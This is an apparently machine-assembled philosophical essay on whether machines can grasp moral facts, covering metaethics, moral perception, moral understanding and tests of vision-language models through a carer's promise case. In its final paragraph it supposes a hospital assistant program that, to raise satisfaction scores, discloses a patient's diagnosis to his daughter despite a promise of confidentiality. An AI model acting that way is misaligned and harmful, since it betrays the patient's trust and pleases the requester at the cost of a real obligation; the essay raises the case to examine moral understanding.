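# Whether machines can grasp moral facts: what grasping involves and how to test for it

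## What the question asks

Moral facts, if there are any, are facts about what is right or wrong, good or bad, such as that torture is wrong or that someone must keep a promise. People usually credit one another with some ability to grasp such facts, which means seeing or understanding them rather than just holding correct opinions about them. Whether a machine could grasp them too is a question for metaethics (the study of what moral claims are about and how anyone could know them), the theory of computation and the philosophy of mind. It has also become a practical question, because people now take moral advice from language models and let these models act on their behalf.

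A carer promises a patient not to tell his family about a diagnosis, and the next day the patient's daughter asks what the doctors found. Most people would say that the carer should keep the promise without lying to the daughter. The carer could instead be a machine, such as an assistant program that tracks the patient's medication and answers the family's messages.

The machine might only give the right verdict. A program with the single rule "never disclose medical information" would turn the daughter away, even if her father had changed his mind that morning and asked it to tell her. A better machine would notice the facts that matter: there was a promise, the patient has not released anyone from it, the daughter is frightened, and the illness may run in the family. But it might still not know why they matter. Moral understanding means knowing why an act is right or wrong well enough to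 explain it and to judge similar new cases. A machine with this understanding could explain that the promise gave the patient control over who knows, and could work out that the duty of silence ends once he has told his daughter himself. Finally, the machine might consider itself bound by the promise, and keep quiet even when telling would be easier and would please the person asking.

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar divides the same material slightly differently. He defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. Recognising and understanding reasons is analytical competence, and being disposed to act on them is practical competence. Lazar points out that each can exist without the other, since some people know what they should do and don't do it, while others act well but would struggle to explain why. So a machine's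 excellent essay about promises is weak evidence that it will keep one.

Jacob Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, also requires the ability to wonder whether an act that fits a formula is right. The carer's silence may be right because it keeps a promise, but "right" cannot simply mean "keeps a promise", since breaking one is sometimes right. A machine that treated "right" as shorthand for a fixed formula, such as keeping promises or satisfying preferences, could never wonder whether keeping this promise was right. Sparks thinks such a machine would make no moral judgements, however well it behaved. He requires only the ability to wonder, which a carer may have without ever using it.

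### What moral facts might be

A moral fact is one kind of normative fact, a fact about what someone ought to do or has reason to do. A recording could establish the ordinary fact that a carer made a promise, but the fact that the carer ought to keep it is normative. Some reasons have little authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* gives the example of a chess player's reason to castle early, which lacks the authority of loyalty to a friend. A machine could miss this difference and follow a rule about promises exactly as it follows the rules of chess.

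Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, makes a moral claim true, and the machine's prospects change with the answer.

Naturalists hold that moral properties are natural properties, perhaps familiar ones such as promoting happiness. People would then learn moral facts by observation and theorising, much as they learn which kinds of upbringing make children honest, and there is no obvious reason a machine could not do the same. A puzzle remains about how anyone discovers which natural properties are the moral ones. G. E. Moore built an argument on this puzzle in 1903. He claimed that a competent speaker can grant that an act has any given natural property and still ask whether it is good. Naturalists reply that people could once ask whether water was H2O, even though the two are the same thing.

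Lu (2026) raises a different difficulty for naturalism in *Meta-ethics and AI*. He argues that what counts as natural may vary with the kind of thinker, because an AI's basic entities are data structures and algorithms, while a human's include neurons, feelings and institutions. This seems to confuse what a thinker is made of with what it thinks about, since the daughter's distress is a natural fact whatever the observer is made of.

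Non-naturalists such as Moore agree that there are moral facts but deny that they are identical with or reducible to natural facts. They must then explain how any mind could come to know moral facts. On some versions of the view, non-natural properties have no causal effects, so the wrongness of breaking the promise cannot act on the carer's eyes or brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* reports the objection that it would be a "cosmic coincidence" if our intuitions tracked such facts reliably. Some non-naturalists answer that we perceive moral properties directly. David Enoch has offered a Darwinian argument that intuitions and moral facts correspond without any causal link between them.

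None of this counts against machines in particular, since causally inert facts can't affect neurons any more than they can affect silicon. Anyone who says that people can grasp non-natural facts and machines cannot has to explain how people do it and why machines can't do the same. If Enoch is right, a model that learned from human writing might even inherit the match between people's moral beliefs and the moral facts.

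Constructivists hold that facts about what we believe, desire or choose determine which moral judgements are correct, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* summarises the view. They deny that moral truths are already there to be discovered. If the relevant facts are people's actual attitudes, a machine that learned those attitudes thoroughly might have learned all there is to know about the promise. But the majority's attitudes would then determine which judgements are correct even when those attitudes are vile, and Sparks notes that majorities have preferred to keep people in subservient roles because of their race or gender.

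Constructivists can avoid this by idealising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) states the view in terms of what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions of choice. A survey of opinion is then not enough, because the machine has to work out what those agents would accept. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, goes further and argues that a moral requirement obliges an agent only because the agent legislates it, by asking whether the principle behind the act could hold for everyone. A role such as carer creates obligations for someone who endorses it on reflection. A machine might calculate what a carer must do and still have no obligation of its own, if it cannot endorse the role.

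Error theorists think there are no moral facts to grasp. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that objective values would be utterly different from anything else in the universe, and concluded that moral claims rest on a mistake. On his view, the carer grasps no moral fact either, and a machine can at most match what people say and do. Non-cognitivists hold that someone who says "the carer must keep quiet" expresses an attitude and does not describe a fact, at least not in the way ordinary beliefs do. For them, the question becomes whether a machine can have that attitude. Lu doubts that non-cognitivism, in its usual form, would fit a morally capable AI, because the AI might reason about right and wrong without emotions or desires.

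Some of the inquiry can proceed without settling whether moral facts exist. Lazar's group studies the moral competence of models without assuming that dilemmas have objectively right answers, on the ground that liberal democracies expect people to differ about deep moral questions. This is a sensible way to study reasoning, but it cannot support the stronger claim that a machine grasps a moral fact, which requires at least one moral fact to exist.

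### How moral facts depend on other facts

Many philosophers who disagree about all this accept that moral facts depend on other facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. A second act that matched the first in every other respect, including the sum, the method, the customers' trust and the consequences, could not be right. Philosophers call this supervenience, meaning that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. The strong form of the thesis is that, necessarily, if an act has a moral property F, it also has some base property G such that, necessarily, everything with G has F. The base property may be very complicated, and might include every detail of the situation.

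Suppose two carers have each promised a patient to keep his illness secret, and one is morally permitted to tell the patient's daughter but the other is not. The two cases must then differ in some other way. Perhaps one patient has released his carer from the promise, or one illness is hereditary and the daughter is deciding whether to have children.

This helps the case for machines a little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* explains that determination is the converse of supervenience, so two cases with the same base facts must have the same moral facts. A system that had all the base facts would need no further moral input. But supervenience only states a pattern of covariation and does not explain it. Cases can differ in many base facts, including the daughter's name, and supervenience leaves open which of these differences matter. It also does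 not guarantee that a finite set of rules, or any computer program, could derive the verdict from the base facts.

### Computation, consciousness and language models

A computation here means a finite step-by-step procedure that a Turing machine could carry out. Alan Turing described this imaginary device in 1936. It moves along a tape one square at a time, reads the symbol there, writes a new one, changes its internal state and may eventually stop. Copeland explains in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain* that Turing modelled it on a human clerk with paper and pencil who follows exact instructions that call for no insight. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate whatever such a clerk could. Copeland complains that philosophers often take the thesis to guarantee that a Turing machine could simulate a brain, which it does not. Citing Turing is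 therefore not enough to show that the carer's judgement is computable.

A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. If the carer feels a pang as she turns the daughter away, the pang is conscious in this sense. Philosophers isolate the idea by imagining a philosophical zombie, a being physically and functionally identical to a normal person but without experience. A zombie carer would keep the promise, explain why and sound sorry about it. Anyone who thinks the zombie still fails to grasp the promise is treating consciousness as part of grasping.

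There is no agreed way to test a machine for consciousness. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model that combines evidence about a system with degrees of confidence in rival theories of consciousness. For current language models, its output ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how they interpreted the evidence and which theories they favoured. They say the spread shows how much the assumptions matter, and warn against reading it as an established range of probabilities.

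A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers train one. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. With text, the network predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the prediction is wrong. Then, in post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples. They also reward it for answers that people prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In subjects such as mathematics and coding, they can reward answers that pass a check. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer.

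Such a model's information about promises therefore comes from human writing, from examples its developers chose and from rewards, some of which track what people like to read. When it tells the daughter that it can't discuss her father's results, it may be responding to the promise or just giving the usual reply to a stranger's medical question. Sparks has a related worry that systems that learn to predict human moral judgements would copy the views of imperfect people at one time and place. And because a language model runs on ordinary digital computers, everything it does is computation. If grasping requires something that no computation supplies, further training won't help.

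### Computing, imitating and grasping

Doubts about machines and morality are about as old as the electronic computer. Turing (1950), in the paper that proposed judging machines by whether their typed answers could pass for a person's, listed things that people said no machine would ever do. The list includes telling right from wrong, falling in love, and enjoying strawberries and cream. Turing remarked that people usually gave no support for these claims, and he suspected they were generalising from the crude machines they had seen. He also thought that many of the claims were disguised arguments from consciousness. If someone described a method by which a machine could do one of these things, critics would object that a mere method was too lowly to count.

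Arguments of this sort often run together three claims:

- Grasping is a computation, so that when the carer understands her promise she is carrying out some step-by-step procedure.
- A computer could imitate the results of grasping, and say and do whatever an understanding carer would.
- A computer that imitated those results would grasp.

Someone can accept that a machine could imitate grasping but deny that it would thereby grasp anything. John Searle takes a similar view of the mind. As Copeland reports it, Searle believes that a computer could simulate the brain's activity perfectly even though the brain is not itself a computer. The usual comparison is with a simulation of digestion, which doesn't digest any pizza. Roger Penrose argues from theorems about the limits of computation that a computer could not even simulate everything the mind does. Someone who thinks that grasping is a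 computation must allow that some possible computer could do it, but need not accept that every successful imitator grasps, because a machine might reach the same answers another way, such as by looking them up in a gigantic table.

The pizza comparison proves little by itself. A simulated calculator really does add, and the two sides disagree about whether understanding a promise is more like adding or digesting. The same dispute appears in recent work on consciousness. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) concedes that a lookup table, or a device that only reproduces outward behaviour, may lack the relevant internal mechanism, but argues that this is no reason to deny consciousness to an artificial system with the right internal causal organisation. Bishop (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, replies that computation is a description observers apply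 to physical processes, and that consciousness depends on physical dynamics with a basis in metabolism. Bishop still leaves open the possibility of artificial consciousness, provided that computation alone is not what produces it.

Tests of what a system says and does measure imitation more directly than grasping. To conclude from them that a system grasps moral facts, we also need an account of what grasping is and some evidence about how the system produced its answers. Lu responds to the worry about mimics by asking what best explains the behaviour, since nobody can rule out every hypothetical mimic. This is reasonable, and it is roughly how people treat one another. But it gives weaker support for grasping in a language model, because training on what understanding people write could also explain the behaviour.

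Anyone who has to judge a claim that a machine grasps moral facts should therefore start by choosing a standard. Seeing that an act is wrong, understanding an obligation and feeling its weight are different achievements, and require different evidence. They should then check whether the chosen standard excludes computation. If it does, no set of good answers could show that a language model meets it. If it doesn't, they can test the system on the promise case, and then on versions that change one important detail, such as whether the patient has released the carer from the promise. Only then do they have evidence to weigh against other explanations of the same answers and against different views of what a moral fact is.

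## First standard: seeing that an act is wrong

People often say that they could see an act was wrong, and some philosophers think this is literally true. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception*, someone comes home to find a stranger hurting an elderly person for entertainment, and immediately believes that it is wrong. Defenders of moral perception hold that seeing the act justifies this belief, even if the witness doesn't reason from a principle about cruelty, much as seeing a cat on a mat justifies believing that it is there.

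The view that people can see that an act is wrong is attractive partly because it makes moral knowledge less mysterious. Most people have never studied ethics, but they still seem to know that some acts are wrong. If they see it, they need no special faculty to know it. This may also be the easiest standard for a machine to meet, since machines already recognise cats, but that depends on what seeing wrongness involves, and defenders of the view disagree about that.

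### Audi's account

Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, starts by distinguishing seeing a wrong act from seeing its wrongness. A dog can watch a stabbing without any sense that it is wrong. People can miss wrongness too. Audi imagines watching a domineering man squeeze a smaller man's hand until it reddens, and realising only later that this was intimidation.

A wrong act is always wrong because of some other feature it has, such as being a lie, a broken promise or a stabbing. These features are the grounds of its wrongness. Audi's central claim is that we see the wrongness by seeing the grounds. People often do or see one thing by doing or seeing another. For example, someone greets a friend by raising a hand, and sees a tree by seeing its shape and the colour of its leaves. Audi thinks wrongness is perceptible in this indirect way, although it is not a sensory property like colour.

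Besides seeing the grounds, which the dog may see too, the perceiver must have a sense of the wrongness that is integrated with seeing them. Suppose that families are queuing for food aid, one box each, and a family smaller than the others gets a larger box. An onlooker sees this and has a sense of injustice. She also feels a connection between what she sees and that sense, so the distribution strikes her as unjust because of the larger box. Normally this disposes her to believe, on that ground and without using any premise, that the distribution is wrong. She need not feel indignant or put the thought into words.

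Seeing that an act is wrong takes some background knowledge. To see that a man is wronging someone by slashing a car's tyres, an onlooker has to know that the man doesn't own the car and understand at least roughly why destroying other people's property matters. The carer's promise is an even clearer case. If the daughter asks a second carer about her father's diagnosis and the carer tells her, only someone who knows about the promise can hear the answer as a betrayal.

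Audi leaves open how far a perceiver needs moral concepts. A child who has no concept of injustice may still be disturbed to see a feverish boy get medicine and an equally feverish girl get none. Audi suggests that this sense that something is unfitting may help children acquire the concept.

### Wrongness as part of the experience

A stronger view, called contentful moral perception, holds that wrongness is part of the content of the experience itself, alongside shape and colour. Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, compares this to the way a tree simply looks like a Scots pine to a skilled forester. An action could likewise look cruel to a skilled moral observer. Audi does not need this view, because he denies that wrongness has its own sensory representation and locates it in the perceiver's response to what she sees.

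The usual argument for the stronger view compares two people looking at the same scene. Preston Werner imagines a father hugging his child in front of an ordinary observer and a second observer who understands other people's mental states but does not share their feelings. The hug moves only the ordinary observer. Werner argues that the best explanation is that only the ordinary observer sees the hug's goodness.

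One simpler explanation is that the first observer has an emotion that the second lacks. Pekka Väyrynen offers another. He describes a wine maker who tastes various qualities in a wine and judges from them that it is fine, and a connoisseur who says he can taste the fineness. Both men may taste the same qualities, and the connoisseur may also judge from them, but so quickly and habitually that he doesn't notice. Väyrynen thinks that people who seem to see goodness do the same. His explanation requires fewer assumptions, since everyone already accepts that people taste qualities and have beliefs.

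### Murdoch on attention

The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch thought moral vision was mostly a matter of how one looks at a particular person. In one of her examples, a mother-in-law thinks her son has married a vulgar, noisy, juvenile girl, though she always treats the girl well. The mother-in-law suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see her daughter-in-law as refreshingly simple, cheerful and youthful. Murdoch supposes the young woman may have emigrated or died by then, so that the only change is in the older woman's mind.

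Ratajczyk (2023), in *Moral Perception as Imaginative Apprehension*, agrees with the philosopher Christopher Cordner that the mother-in-law has found no new details. Her attention has become what Murdoch called "a just and loving gaze". Ratajczyk concludes that moral perception is an imaginative exploration of particular people and situations, and that theories about registering properties such as wrongness leave most of it out. The carer might similarly come to see the daughter who keeps asking about her father as frightened rather than as a nuisance.

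The mother-in-law could be talking herself into a kinder opinion. Murdoch answers that love, in her sense, is the discovery that something other than oneself is real, and that the ego usually gets in the way. Even if this is true, the mother-in-law has no independent way to check whether her second look is more accurate than her first.

### No look and no effects

A common objection is that wrongness doesn't look like anything. A lie, a theft and a stabbing have no visible feature in common. Justin McBrayer replies that danger has no single look either, yet people can see that a rattlesnake or a loaded gun is dangerous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he doesn't address the critics' probable meaning, that there is nothing it is like to see wrongness.

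Audi says the experience of seeing that an act is wrong can be a feeling that the act doesn't fit its context. He thinks it is a mistake to expect a picture of wrongness, since nobody expects one when they hear a lie. Jonathan Dancy objected that outrage added to the sight of a stabbing does not amount to a perception of wrongness. Audi answers that the sense of wrongness is integrated with the sight, not merely added to it. His answer depends heavily on what he means by "integrated", and his examples explain the term better than his definition does.

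The causal objection is that people can perceive only what affects them, and on some views wrongness has no effects. The objection doesn't arise for naturalists. Audi responds by comparing the case to recognising a friend, Rosaria, at an airport. Her colours and shapes are the main causes of the recognition, and the property of being Rosaria isn't a cause of it. Likewise, the slashing of the tyres can cause an onlooker to see that it is wrong, even if its wrongness causes nothing. McBrayer adds that perception needs a connection that isn't accidental, and that the supervenience of moral facts on natural facts supplies one.

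These replies seem adequate about causation. But supervenience does not guarantee that a perceiver reacts to the right natural facts. Someone brought up to find mixed marriages repellent will react to one just as immediately as the onlooker does to the wrong act.

### Fast inference from what one already believes

Faraci, in *A Hard Look at Moral Perception*, grants for the sake of argument that people perceive moral properties, but denies that perception can be the original source of their moral knowledge. In his example, a bus cuts off Norm and Vera, Vera scowls, and Norm sees that she is angry. Norm cannot read her mind, so he sees the anger by seeing the scowl, and this gives him knowledge only if he already knows that scowls go with anger. Faraci generalises this into a principle he calls Mediation: if a perception of one thing rests on an experience of something else, it yields knowledge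 only when background knowledge connects the two.

He then argues that wrongness is like anger in this respect. In an example of Gilbert Harman's, a passer-by comes across children setting fire to a cat and sees that this is wrong. If the cat were a convincing robot and the fire a hologram, the children would not be torturing anything, but the passer-by would still seem to see both torture and wrongness. His perception of wrongness therefore depends on his experience of the non-moral features. Faraci expects the same result in every case, and concludes that moral perception gives knowledge only to people who already know some "moral bridge principle", such as that torturing cats is wrong.

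It is hard to see how they could have learned all such principles by perception. If they perceived that an earlier act of torture was wrong, by Mediation they needed a principle for that perception too. If they worked out the principle by reflection, it did not originally come from perception.

One reply is that seeing the suffering and seeing the wrongness are a single experience, as seeing certain shapes and colours may simply be seeing a bus. Faraci admits he has no decisive argument against this, but he finds it implausible because someone without empathy could see the cat's suffering and have no experience of wrongness.

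Werner instead replies that Mediation is too demanding if it requires perceivers to be able to state what they know. People see chairs without being able to state a theory of chairs. They need only some information, below the level of belief, that reliably leads them from how an object looks to seeing it as a chair. Audi similarly thinks that a child who sees a stabbing may have a basis for thinking it wrong before she has any general belief about stabbings.

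If Werner is right, the standard is easier for machines to meet, because a trained network contains many unstated transitions of this kind. But someone still has to explain why the transitions are reliable. If the network learned from pictures that people had labelled "wrong" or "not wrong", the explanation depends on those labels, and Faraci can ask how the labellers knew which acts were wrong.

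### Attention and emotion

Jonna Vance and Preston Werner have since proposed a more modest theory, attentional moral perception. On this theory, people's perceptual attention tends to go to the features that make acts right or wrong, such as someone wincing in pain, and nobody has to perceive the wrongness itself. For example, one passenger in a subway car may notice that a woman is uncomfortable while another does not.

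Hutton accepts that people attend in this way but thinks it leaves too much unexplained. A passenger who notices the discomfort still has to get from a non-moral fact to a moral one, and few valid inferences lead from purely non-moral premises to a moral conclusion. Attention also doesn't explain why people sometimes abandon their moral beliefs after an experience. As a young man, Tolstoy believed that progress could justify capital punishment. Then he watched an execution in Paris, heard the severed heads thump into the box, and concluded that no theory could justify it. He already knew what a guillotine does, so he can hardly have changed his mind because he learned a new fact about it.

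Hutton's explanation is that Tolstoy felt horror. An emotion such as horror or anger presents its object as bad, which gives a person some reason to believe the object is bad, even if that conflicts with her existing principles. Emotions also draw on memory and background knowledge, so they can respond to facts nobody can see, such as yesterday's promise. And they direct attention, which may be why decent people notice the woman's discomfort.

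Emotions can be badly wrong. Hutton grants that some people grow up feeling hostile towards others who have done no harm, but he argues that basing beliefs on emotions can still be reliable for someone who discards the emotions she has grounds to distrust. This works only if she can spot most of the misleading ones, and people in a community that shares a prejudice have few occasions to do so.

### Experiments on people

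Psychologists have looked for signs that moral content affects perception itself. In *The moral pop-out effect*, Gantman and Van Bavel (2014) ran three experiments in which people briefly saw strings of letters and judged whether each was a word. They recognised moral words, such as "kill" and "should", more often than non-moral words of similar length and frequency, such as "die" and "could". The advantage appeared only when the letters stayed on the screen for roughly 40 to 60 milliseconds, about the time people need to begin seeing them reliably.

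Gantman and Van Bavel's *Exposure to Justice Diminishes Moral Perception* (2016) reports two later experiments that show roughly how large the effect is. In the first, 79 students looked at a poster of eleven wanted murderers, then saw each string for 40 milliseconds. They recognised 63% of the moral words and 58% of the others. In the second, 85 students read a news story about a killing, then saw each string for 40 to 60 milliseconds. They recognised 75% of the moral words and 67% of the others.

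The gap was wider among students whose poster or story left killers at large:

| What the students had seen | Moral words recognised | Non-moral words recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, 2 of 11 men arrested | 61% | 53% |
| Poster, 8 of 11 men arrested | 65% | 62% |
| News story, killer still free | 79% | 69% |
| News story, killer in prison | 71% | 66% |

Gantman and Van Bavel infer that an unsatisfied desire for justice makes moral words easier to detect. The evidence for this is weak. In both experiments, the effect of the poster or story on the gap was borderline statistically significant, and in the first experiment they added 40 students after analysing the results from 39.

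Firestone and Scholl (2015), in *Enhanced visual awareness for morality and pajamas?*, attributed the basic effect to priming. Moral words are related in meaning, so reading one makes the next easier to recognise. They reproduced the effect with moral words and found a similar one with words about fashion, such as "pajamas". If they are right, the effect comes from memory and is not specific to morality.

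Gantman and Van Bavel reply that students who saw the poster with most of the men still free showed the effect on the first trial, before one moral word could prime another. The poster itself might have primed the words, although students who saw a nearly identical poster with most of the men arrested showed no such effect. This analysis was exploratory, and Gantman and Van Bavel concede that their method cannot fully separate seeing a word from having it ready in memory. In any case, recognising the word "cruel" is very different from seeing that an act is cruel.

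A study using pictures comes closer to that. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic detection of moral information*, recorded the brain activity of 20 students while pictures of moral or immoral behaviour appeared for 300 milliseconds each. In one phase the students ignored the pictures and watched for small changes in a central cross, and in the other they looked for a house or a forest among the pictures. Most pictures in a run showed one kind of behaviour, moral or immoral, and occasionally a picture showed the other kind. Unexpected pictures of immoral behaviour produced an early brain response that was equally strong in both phases, while unexpected pictures of moral behaviour produced only a later response.

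Every picture served as the usual kind in some runs and as the exception in others, which helps to rule out simple visual differences. But viewers rated the immoral pictures as far more harmful, averaging 7.0 on a nine-point scale against 1.4 for the moral ones. The students' brains may have registered harm rather than wrongness, and harm can occur without wrongdoing, as in surgery.

The result fits the attentional theory better than it fits contentful moral perception, for which Hutton finds no experimental support. But *Seeing Wrongness* (2024) objects that the evidence for the attentional theory depends mainly on cognitive processes that interact with perception.

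### What a machine would need

For contentful moral perception, a machine would need a camera or other sensors, and training that let it recognise wrongness as readily as it recognises a pine tree. The machine would also need experiences, since the theory is about their content. Audi's theory requires experiences too, because he holds that all perception appears in some way in consciousness. A weaker version of his theory could drop only this requirement. The machine would still have to judge the act wrong because of the features that make it wrong, but it wouldn't need to be able to cite a principle.

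Attentional moral perception is the least demanding, since the machine only has to pick out the right features. Murdoch would want the machine to be able to doubt its first description of someone and look again. On Hutton's view, the machine needs emotions or something that serves the same function.

Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, have the sensors and the trained recognition. Their early results were poor. In one *REVAL* (2025) test, 26 models judged whether pictured behaviour was morally wrong. The 24 open models scored 48% to 59%, where guessing would give about 50%. GPT-4o scored 71% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 73%. All these models are now several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

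Better scores would be weak evidence that a model can see that an act is wrong, because they measure agreement with human labels. The pictures in that test also came with text, so a model might get its verdict from the words. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes the precaution of using only pictures without captions, 1,264 of them from one collection.

*MM-SCALE* (2026) is more informative because it also tested whether the models relied on the right evidence. It paired 8,444 images with 21,977 possible actions, so most images came with several. Human judges rated how acceptable each action was on a five-point scale and recorded whether they had relied on the image, the text or both. The models had to rate the actions, rank those that shared an image, and give reasons based on the evidence that had mattered to the human judges. The models often described the image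 without making their verdict depend on it.

On the weakened version of Audi's theory, the models fail to connect the wrongness with its grounds. They are like someone who mentions the larger box but does not call the distribution unjust because of it. They do not clearly satisfy the attentional theory either, since attending to a feature is of little use if it does not affect the judgement. The models may have used the image and explained themselves badly, because a model's stated reasons need not match what produced its answer.

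Changing the input is a more direct check. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) describes tests that change what a model receives but not the moral situation, so any change in the verdict counts as instability. The opposite test would keep the picture and change a fact that makes the act wrong, for instance by telling the model that the man slashing the tyres owns the car and is about to scrap it. A model that had only learned to associate slashed tyres with wrongdoing would still judge the act wrong.

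## Second standard: understanding an obligation

People know many moral truths only because someone told them. Suppose the carer is new to the job and cannot decide whether to answer the daughter's question. She asks an experienced nurse, who says that telling the daughter would be wrong but doesn't explain why. The nurse is reliable and the carer believes her, so the carer probably now knows that telling would be wrong. But she can't explain why to the daughter, and if the patient changes his mind tomorrow, she will have to ask the nurse again.

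Many philosophers find something odd about relying on moral testimony, which means taking someone else's word on a moral question, but not about taking a stranger's word for the time of a train. Alison Hills traces the oddity to the fact that testimony usually doesn't provide moral understanding. In one of her examples, Eleanor begins to wonder whether eating meat is wrong, asks a trustworthy friend, and accepts without further thought that it is. Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why, and Hills thinks people should want to understand.

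Hearing the reason does not always help. If the nurse had added "because you promised him", the carer would know why telling is wrong, but she might still not know what to do when the patient says she can tell his son. Hills concludes that understanding why an act is wrong takes more than knowing why it is. Paulina Sliwa disagrees, and treats moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong. Both are looking for an ability rather than a set of true beliefs, so their disagreement matters less for judging a machine than it might seem.

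Nearly everything a language model has learned about promises comes from what people wrote, so it is testimony in a loose sense. That alone doesn't count against the model. Parents also start by telling children to keep their promises, and most children eventually no longer need to be told.

### Hills's six abilities

Hills describes understanding as a set of abilities. Let *p* be a moral claim and *q* the reason it is true. In the promise case, *p* is that it would be wrong for the carer to tell the daughter, and *q* is that the carer promised the patient she would keep silent, and he has not released her from the promise. Hills uses *p′* and *q′* for a similar but not identical claim and the reason for it. Someone who understands why *p* is true believes *p*, believes that *q* is the reason, and can normally do six things.

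| Ability | Test on the promise case | Answer that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why *p* | The nurse explains that the patient wanted to decide who hears the news. The daughter objects that she is family. | Being family does not make the decision hers, so the nurse's explanation still holds. |
| Explain why *p* in one's own words | Explain it to the daughter without using "promise" or "confidential". | He spoke on the understanding that he would choose who else knew, and telling her would take that choice away. |
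| Conclude that *p* from the information that *q* | The case notes describe the promise and do not mention right or wrong. The daughter asks what the doctors found. | It would be wrong to tell her. |
| Conclude that *p′* from the information that *q′* | The patient has told his daughter what illness he has, but not how long he is likely to live. | The carer may discuss the illness but not the outlook. |
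| Given that *p*, supply the explanation *q* | The notes state that telling would be wrong. They also mention the promise, the visiting hours and the daughter's fear. | The promise makes it wrong. The daughter's fear counts the other way. |
| Given that *p′*, supply the explanation *q′* | A cleaner who promised nothing overheard the diagnosis, and did wrong by telling a neighbour. | The cleaner broke no promise, but passed on something private that the patient had not chosen to share. |

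Some of these tests are much easier to pass without understanding than others. A language model's training data contains many explanations of why people should keep secrets, so the model could paraphrase one. The case of the cleaner is a better test because the usual explanation of why betraying a secret is wrong, that it breaks a promise, is incorrect there. The case of the daughter who knows half the truth is a good test for the same reason. Testers should write new cases of this kind, since the published ones may be in a model's training data.

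The machine must also have the concepts in the answers. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, suggests that possessing a concept may require being able to recombine it with others. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary, for example, can also think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. A machine that can think that the carer owes the patient silence should then be able to think that the patient owes the carer silence, and perhaps to describe a situation in which that would be true. Semler also thinks having moral concepts plausibly involves distinguishing moral norms from conventional ones. For example, a hospital could abolish its uniform rule by announcing the change, but it could not release the carer from her promise that way.

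Hills's list favours articulate people. A kind carer who keeps every confidence but can't say why when asked would do badly on half of it, while a fluent cynic would do well. Hills says only that people who understand can normally do these things, and to different degrees, so the carer may still understand a good deal. Language models have the opposite profile to the carer's, since they are best at explaining.

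### Reasoning about what would change

Xingming Hu offers a less demanding account, on which grasping a proposition means processing it in a way that lets the thinker reason about what would follow if things were different. The carer could memorise the sentence "he has not released me from my promise" and repeat it whenever the daughter asks, without grasping it. She grasps it if she can work out what would change if he had released her, had allowed her to tell only his son, or had made her promise by threatening to get her sacked.

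Hu's proposal suits the testing of machines because it does not mention experience and the tester only has to alter a fact and ask again. It also separates grasping from having a settled opinion. If the patient dies, it is unclear whether the carer must still keep quiet. His death raises the question because he can no longer release her. Someone who sees this has grasped more than someone who confidently answers yes but can't say how his death is relevant.

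Reasoning about an obligation, however, differs from reasoning about what people regard as an obligation. An anthropologist may know exactly when a community would consider an oath void, and answer every question about altered cases correctly, without thinking that the oath binds anyone. Similarly, a model that learned about promises from human writing might pass all of Hills's tests and handle every change of fact while only reporting how people talk about promises. More questions of the same kind won't show whether this is the case, because the anthropologist would answer those correctly too.

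### From "it would be wrong" to "I shouldn't"

Hills's abilities all concern why an act is right or wrong. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, argues that someone could have this kind of understanding and still not see how an act's rightness or wrongness bears on what to do. He imagines a hedge fund manager who is thinking of buying the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need and raising its price. The manager accepts that this would be wrong, and he can explain that he could not justify it to the people who could no longer afford the medicine, because they could reasonably reject any principle that let someone profit at the expense of their health. But he doesn't see why he should justify himself to them. He thinks he should do whatever makes the most money, so he buys the rights and raises the price.

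According to Dishaw, the manager understands why the act is wrong but not how its wrongness bears on what he should do. The obvious objection is that he understands perfectly well and, like the amoralist of the philosophy textbooks, doesn't care. Dishaw answers by describing a second manager who concludes that he should not raise the price but raises it anyway for the profit. The second manager fails only in motivation. The first never concludes that he shouldn't raise the price, so the two differ in what they believe as well as in what they want.

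A subtler objection is that someone who sees no reason to avoid wrongdoing doesn't know what wrongness is, and therefore can't understand why anything is wrong. Dishaw thinks this demands too much. In his example, Noor believes that "bachelor" also covers husbands who haven't spoken to their wives for more than a month. She is mistaken about what a bachelor is, but she still understands why her irascible, selfish brother is one. Dishaw argues that the manager's mistake is similar, because it doesn't concern the features that make the price rise wrong.

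The comparison with Noor is only partly convincing. She is mistaken about a few odd cases at the edge of the concept, whereas the manager is mistaken about how wrongness bears on anyone's conduct, which may be close to the concept's centre. He could be using "wrong" as the anthropologist would. Whichever side is right, he lacks part of a full understanding of an obligation.

A machine could easily be like him. Suppose the hospital has told its assistant program to raise the families' satisfaction scores. If someone asks whether it would be wrong to tell the daughter, the program explains well why it would. But when the daughter writes, the program works out which reply would please her most and sends her the diagnosis, without taking the promise into account. Asking the program why telling her is wrong would not reveal this failure.

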